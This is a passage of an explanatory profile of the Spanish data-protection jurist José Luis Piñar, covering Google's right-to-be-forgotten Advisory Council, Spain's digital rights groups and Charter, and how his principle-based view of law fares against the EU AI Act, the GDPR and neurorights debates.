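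In February 2015 the Council advised Google to consider the person's role in public life and the type, source and age of the information. The report had no legal standing, as SCL's *Google Advisory Council Reports on RtbF* (2015) pointed out. In *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on "Right to be Forgotten"*, the German lawyer Niko Härting (2015) found every criterion convincing but complained that the Council had not ranked them. The Council counted public health as a strong reason to keep a link and falsehood as a strong reason to remove one, but did not explain what to do with a false article about public health.

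The Council's most disputed recommendation was that Google should remove links only from its European sites. Agence Europe's *Google not yet ready to de-reference '.com' links* (2015) reported that the Article 29 Working Party, where Piñar had been vice-chair, wanted google.com included. The Council acknowledged that worldwide removal might protect people more completely. But according to IAPP's *Google advisors recommend limited RTBF scope*, it argued that people outside Europe had their own right to find information, and that repressive governments might cite the precedent to justify censorship. Google had often told the hearings that only 5% of European users switched to google.com. Two researchers at KU Leuven, writing for LSE, noted that this figure covered all searches, while the ruling concerned searches for people's names. Someone looking up a job applicant by name has more reason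 to switch.

Some critics questioned the Council's independence. Eerke Boiten, a British computer scientist, wrote in The Conversation's *Google's lip service to privacy* that Google's agenda was apparent in the report. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thought guidance should come primarily from the independent data protection authorities, with the Council's findings as one contribution. The members replied in The Next Web's *Google's advisory committee says no to global right to be forgotten* (2015) that Google had paid only their expenses and that they had signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement. This answers the charge that Google paid for the advice but does not address Piñar's other tie to the company, the university chair, though neither Boiten nor ARTICLE 19 criticized him individually.

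Piñar's own position is harder to establish. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger dissented on the European limit, and Wales objected to making a company the judge of fundamental rights at all. Härting named Floridi and two others as the only members who had not added a dissenting opinion, which implies that Piñar did add one. Härting did not describe it, so Piñar may not have agreed with either Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger or Wales.

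The Court of Justice settled the main territorial question in September 2019, in a case between Google and the French authority. EU law requires a search engine to remove links from its versions for all the member states and to discourage users in the EU from getting round the removal, but it does not require removal worldwide. The ruling was close to the Council's recommendation, although the Court left national authorities free to order global removal where their own law allows it.

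## How did he turn to digital rights and AI, and what has he argued?

Piñar's work on digital rights grew out of his work on privacy. In 2017 he directed *Smart Cities: Derecho y Técnica para una ciudad más habitable* ("law and technology for a more liveable city"), a multi-author book on cities that use data to run their services. He later cited it for the view that people should not have to turn themselves into a database to live as they choose.

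Digital rights are existing rights adapted to digital life and new ones proposed for it, such as access to the internet. In 2017 Spain's Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital formed a working group to decide whether citizens needed any new ones. Its press note, *Integrantes del Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos*, lists seven members. Three had ties to technology companies. Piñar held the Google chair, Ricard Martínez ran a Microsoft chair, and Christoph Steck was policy director at Telefónica. Two others came from internet users' associations and one from European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The seventh was Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, an administrative lawyer and former justice minister. He and Piñar later directed *Sociedad Digital y Derecho* (2018), a collective volume on law in digital society.

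Piñar's own opinions are clearest in *Derecho e innovación tecnológica*, the lecture he gave to his law faculty on 8 February 2018.

### Algorithms and identity

Early in the lecture Piñar described that year's Dakar Rally, where fifty drivers each morning swallowed a pill containing a chip that let the organisers monitor their physical condition remotely during the race. The drivers knew about the chip, but he feared that others might use similar devices on people without their knowledge. He endorsed Stefano Rodotà's "right to make the chip silent", meaning a right to switch off any chip in a badge, car or home that is sending data to somebody else.

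His argument about algorithms goes beyond surveillance to their effect on identity. When a company infers someone's tastes from what they do online and shows them music, trips and products to match, that person will probably be comfortable with the result and have little reason to object. But they come across fewer unfamiliar things, and the system may gradually redirect their tastes or even define them. Piñar concluded that algorithms can form a person's identity from outside, which makes the person easier to control. He thought this called into question the free development of personality, which the Spanish Constitution names among the foundations of political order.

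Data protection law is poorly suited to this kind of harm because it depends heavily on people consenting, objecting or complaining, and here they like what they are getting. But Piñar offered no evidence of how common the problem is. In 2022, Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues at the Reuters Institute reviewed research on news audiences and found no support for the idea that algorithms shut people into "filter bubbles". Their finding weakens his claim but does not refute it, because news is narrower than the music, leisure and shopping he had in mind.

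### Principles before detailed rules

To explain what law could do, Piñar used a debate between two Italians, the jurist Natalino Irti and the philosopher Emanuele Severino, which he said he cited constantly. Irti held that law always gives order to whatever it regulates, while Severino thought technology would become the rule that governs everything else. Piñar wanted a dialogue between law and technology that included ethics, because he thought law was not enough on its own. He pointed to research ethics committees and to an ethics group that the European Data Protection Supervisor had set up.

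Piñar did not say who should decide when the three disagree. An ethics committee may object to something the law allows, but it usually cannot stop it. His partial answer was that ethics should enter the law through general principles.

Here he read out the long passage by García de Enterría on legal principles. He drew from it the practical rule that the newer and more specific a subject is, the more lawyers should rely on principles. Rules tied too closely to one technology may be obsolete before anyone has fully applied them.

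He thought a statute should lay down both principles and the procedures that make them effective. Self-regulation, such as industry codes of conduct, could then adapt them to particular cases. But he held that a code counts as regulation only if it binds the companies that sign it, and that self-regulation may never define fundamental rights. For example, a group of banks could agree on how to explain a refused loan, but could not decide whether customers have a right to an explanation.

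Piñar admitted that this model gives regulators and judges much more discretion. He said they must therefore explain their decisions more fully, especially when they impose penalties.

### How the argument fares against the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on a level of detail that Piñar had warned against. Cotino Hueso (2024), who later became president of the AEPD, describes the Act's main parts in his guide *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea*. They include bans on unacceptable uses, a long list of duties for "high-risk" systems, rules on what people must be told when they deal with certain systems, and obligations for general-purpose models.

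Some of that detail soon became outdated. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

The GDPR rests on a short list of principles and applies to AI without amendment. In a talk in November 2025, Cotino (2026) said that the legislation on AI was still not completely clear, and that a Spanish bill had not yet settled what each authority would supervise. But he had no doubt that data protection law applies in full whenever an AI system processes personal data.

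But even a law that fully applies can leave people unsure what to do. By May 2026 the same regulator was asking for "clear" rules on using personal data to train AI, as reported in Ecija's *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). A developer who wants to train a model on millions of web pages knows from the GDPR that the processing must be fair and limited to what is necessary, but not which pages to leave out.

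Applying general principles can also be slow. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs collected across the internet. The Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities each fined it under the GDPR, in separate cases between 2022 and 2024. The AI Act bans the untargeted collection of facial images for such databases outright. In Spain, the transparency foundation Civio asked in 2018 for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity. Seven years later, in 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand it over, relying on the general right to public information.

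Piñar's preference is therefore best justified for problems that legislators cannot foresee. Once a harm is familiar, a specific ban protects people sooner and makes it clearer to companies what the law forbids.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which consists largely of principles, is closer to what he recommended. *La regulacion de la IA en Europa* (2025) notes that negotiators finished it within days of the AI Act in March 2024. The convention will probably age better, but it leaves each state considerable room to decide how to apply those principles to private companies.

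The AI Act also partly resembles Piñar's mixed model, because it leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, in which industry takes part. This creates a problem for his second limit. A standard for testing whether a recruitment system is biased will influence how much unequal treatment the system can produce, which comes close to letting industry help define the right to equality.

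### The right not to be digital

Piñar welcomed the idea of new digital rights but worried that legislators would grant them only to people who were online. He said that "person" is the noun and "digital" merely an adjective, and that rights belong first to the person. He argued that these include a right not to be digital, his term for the freedom to deal with public authorities and exercise rights without digital means.

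His example came from Spanish administrative procedure. Law 11/2007, the electronic access law he had already written about, gave people the right to deal with public authorities online. Law 39/2015 made this a duty for companies, professionals who must belong to a professional body, public employees and some others. The 2015 law also required authorities to make electronic communication available. Piñar said that having the tools to be digital is very different from having to be digital, and he thought the requirement did not justify making electronic communication the only channel.

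The change was less abrupt than his account suggests. The 2007 law already let authorities issue regulations requiring electronic communication from companies and from groups of people who could be expected to have the means. The 2015 law also leaves most individuals free to choose, and a large company is unlikely to suffer digital exclusion. The example is more convincing for smaller bodies such as associations of flat owners, which must also communicate electronically, even if the chair is a retired neighbour who has never used a digital certificate.

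A later tax case fits his distinction more closely. In July 2023 the Supreme Court annulled a ministerial order that required all income tax returns to be filed electronically, because the law gave individual taxpayers a right to use electronic means and the ministry had made it a general duty. That December the government changed the statute, which now allows compulsory electronic filing if the tax agency provides personal help to those who need it. Such help serves people who cannot use a computer but not those who would rather not, and Piñar meant the right not to be digital to protect both.

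He also supported a right to internet access, because education, free expression and even access to the courts increasingly depend on it. The two rights are compatible because both leave the choice to the individual.

For people with disabilities, he proposed a principle of "inclusion by design and by default", modelled on privacy by design. Developers of any innovation that might affect disabled people's quality of life would have to ensure from the start that it excluded none of them, and choose the most inclusive solution available. He also suggested an "inclusion impact assessment". The principle is stricter than the EU's Accessibility Act, which has applied to many products and services since June 2025 but excuses businesses from changes that would impose a disproportionate burden. Piñar mentioned no such exception, and without one a small improvement in access could justify almost any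 cost.

### What he said about AI

AI takes up little of the lecture. Piñar repeated Stephen Hawking's warning that it might be humanity's greatest discovery and also its last. He stressed that AI cannot work without data, which connected it to his own field. He cited a 2009 forecast by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that human-level AI might arrive between 2030 and 2100. By late 2026, some forecasters thought it could come before 2030.

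Near the end he asked how the law should organise decision-making when AI takes part in legal relations, and what system of liability the law will need. He said that the two questions would take a lifetime to answer.

The EU has since dealt with part of the liability question. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so many claims against the businesses and authorities that use these systems still depend on national law.

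### The 2018 law and the Charter

When he gave the lecture, Piñar was already chairing the section of the codification commission that, according to *Dr José Luis Piñar*, drafted Spain's data protection law of 5 December 2018. The law is also Spain's first general statute on digital rights, because its Title X covers matters such as internet access, workers' right to disconnect and what happens to people's accounts after they die.

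Congress added Title X to the government's 2017 bill the following year, mainly through amendments by the Socialist group, so the title did not come from the commission. Artemi Rallo, who had succeeded Piñar at the AEPD, was one of the Socialist deputies working on the bill. Piñar therefore contributed, with others, to the statute's data protection text, but Title X is not evidence of his influence.

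In 2020 the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA) appointed a group of experts, including five of the seven members of the 2017 working group, to prepare the Charter of Digital Rights. The acknowledgements in La Moncloa's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021) list de la Quadra-Salcedo as coordinator, five other people as rapporteurs, and twelve further experts, including Piñar.

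According to a footnote in SEDIA's draft *Carta de Derechos Digitales*, the experts had not agreed on everything and did not necessarily share all its proposals. The final version has the same note. The government had presented the draft as written by the experts, but it presented the final Charter, of July 2021, as based on their work. A public consultation took place between the two versions. The engineers' association AEIT counted two rounds and more than 250 contributions.

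Under the Charter's section on AI, people may ask for human supervision and may challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially. Another section covers public authorities, which should assess an algorithm's effect on digital rights before using it to automate decisions. They should also disclose which data the system uses and its margin of error, and give their reasons in language people can understand. If an official departs from the system's recommendation, the person affected can ask why. Discretionary decisions stay with humans unless the law provides otherwise.

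These provisions partly answer Piñar's question about decisions. They also apply to new tools the traditional administrative law requirement that authorities give reasons. This does not prove that he wrote them, since de la Quadra-Salcedo and at least one of the rapporteurs, Susana de la Sierra, are also administrative lawyers.

The Charter also promises alternatives in the physical world, on equal terms, to people who cannot or do not want to use digital means. This is very close to the right not to be digital, but it excludes people whom the law already obliges to use digital means, such as those in Piñar's 2018 example. Piñar had also spoken of a need to shape new rights, including internet access, whereas the Charter is not intended to create new fundamental rights, according to the La Moncloa text.

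The Charter is not binding, so nobody can win a case on it alone. The government has continued to promote it. The BOE (2024) published an agreement between the public body Red.es and several universities and foundations to set up a space to monitor digital rights.

### Neurorights and the AI Act

From September 2021 to August 2025, Piñar led a research project on digital identity, fundamental rights and neurorights, with €52,635 in funding from the Ministry of Science and Innovation. Neurorights are proposed rights that would protect mental privacy, identity and free will against technologies that read or alter brain activity. They relate to his earlier worry about identity being formed from outside, since a device that acts on the brain could influence a person more directly than any advertisement.

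The team held four international conferences and seminars in six European cities, and produced three books, 32 book chapters and 30 articles, according to Universidad CEU San Pablo's *Identidad digital, derechos fundamentales y neuroderechos*. By the university's own assessment, the project contributed decisively to the European debate on data governance and AI ethics, but the number of publications is weak evidence of their influence. The total covers the whole team, so it doesn't show how many Piñar wrote.

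One of the conference themes was neurorights as new fundamental rights, but Spanish legislators have been more cautious. The Charter provides only that the law *may* regulate neurotechnology, for purposes such as keeping brain data confidential and protecting people's control over their identity. A later draft bill adopts the same terms for healthcare but, as Rollnert Liern (2026) notes, also states that neurorights are not really a separate legal category because they derive from existing fundamental rights. There is a good case for that view, since someone whose headset sends brain recordings to a company can already rely on data protection law. New rights would add more where a device changes what a person wants or decides, because data rules do not address that directly.

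Piñar appears to have published little under his own name on the AI Act. He may have discussed it in some of the project's articles or chapters, which the university counts but does not list by title. He works close to the subject. He directs the journal *Revista Derecho Digital e Innovación*, was vice-president of the technology law section of the Royal Academy of Jurisprudence and Legislation by 2017, and is listed by the AEPD among the academics and officials connected with its new journal. Those positions mostly involve selecting or presenting other people's work, so his opinion of the Act can't be inferred from them. The 2018 lecture, which he gave more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, is still the fullest statement of his views on AI.
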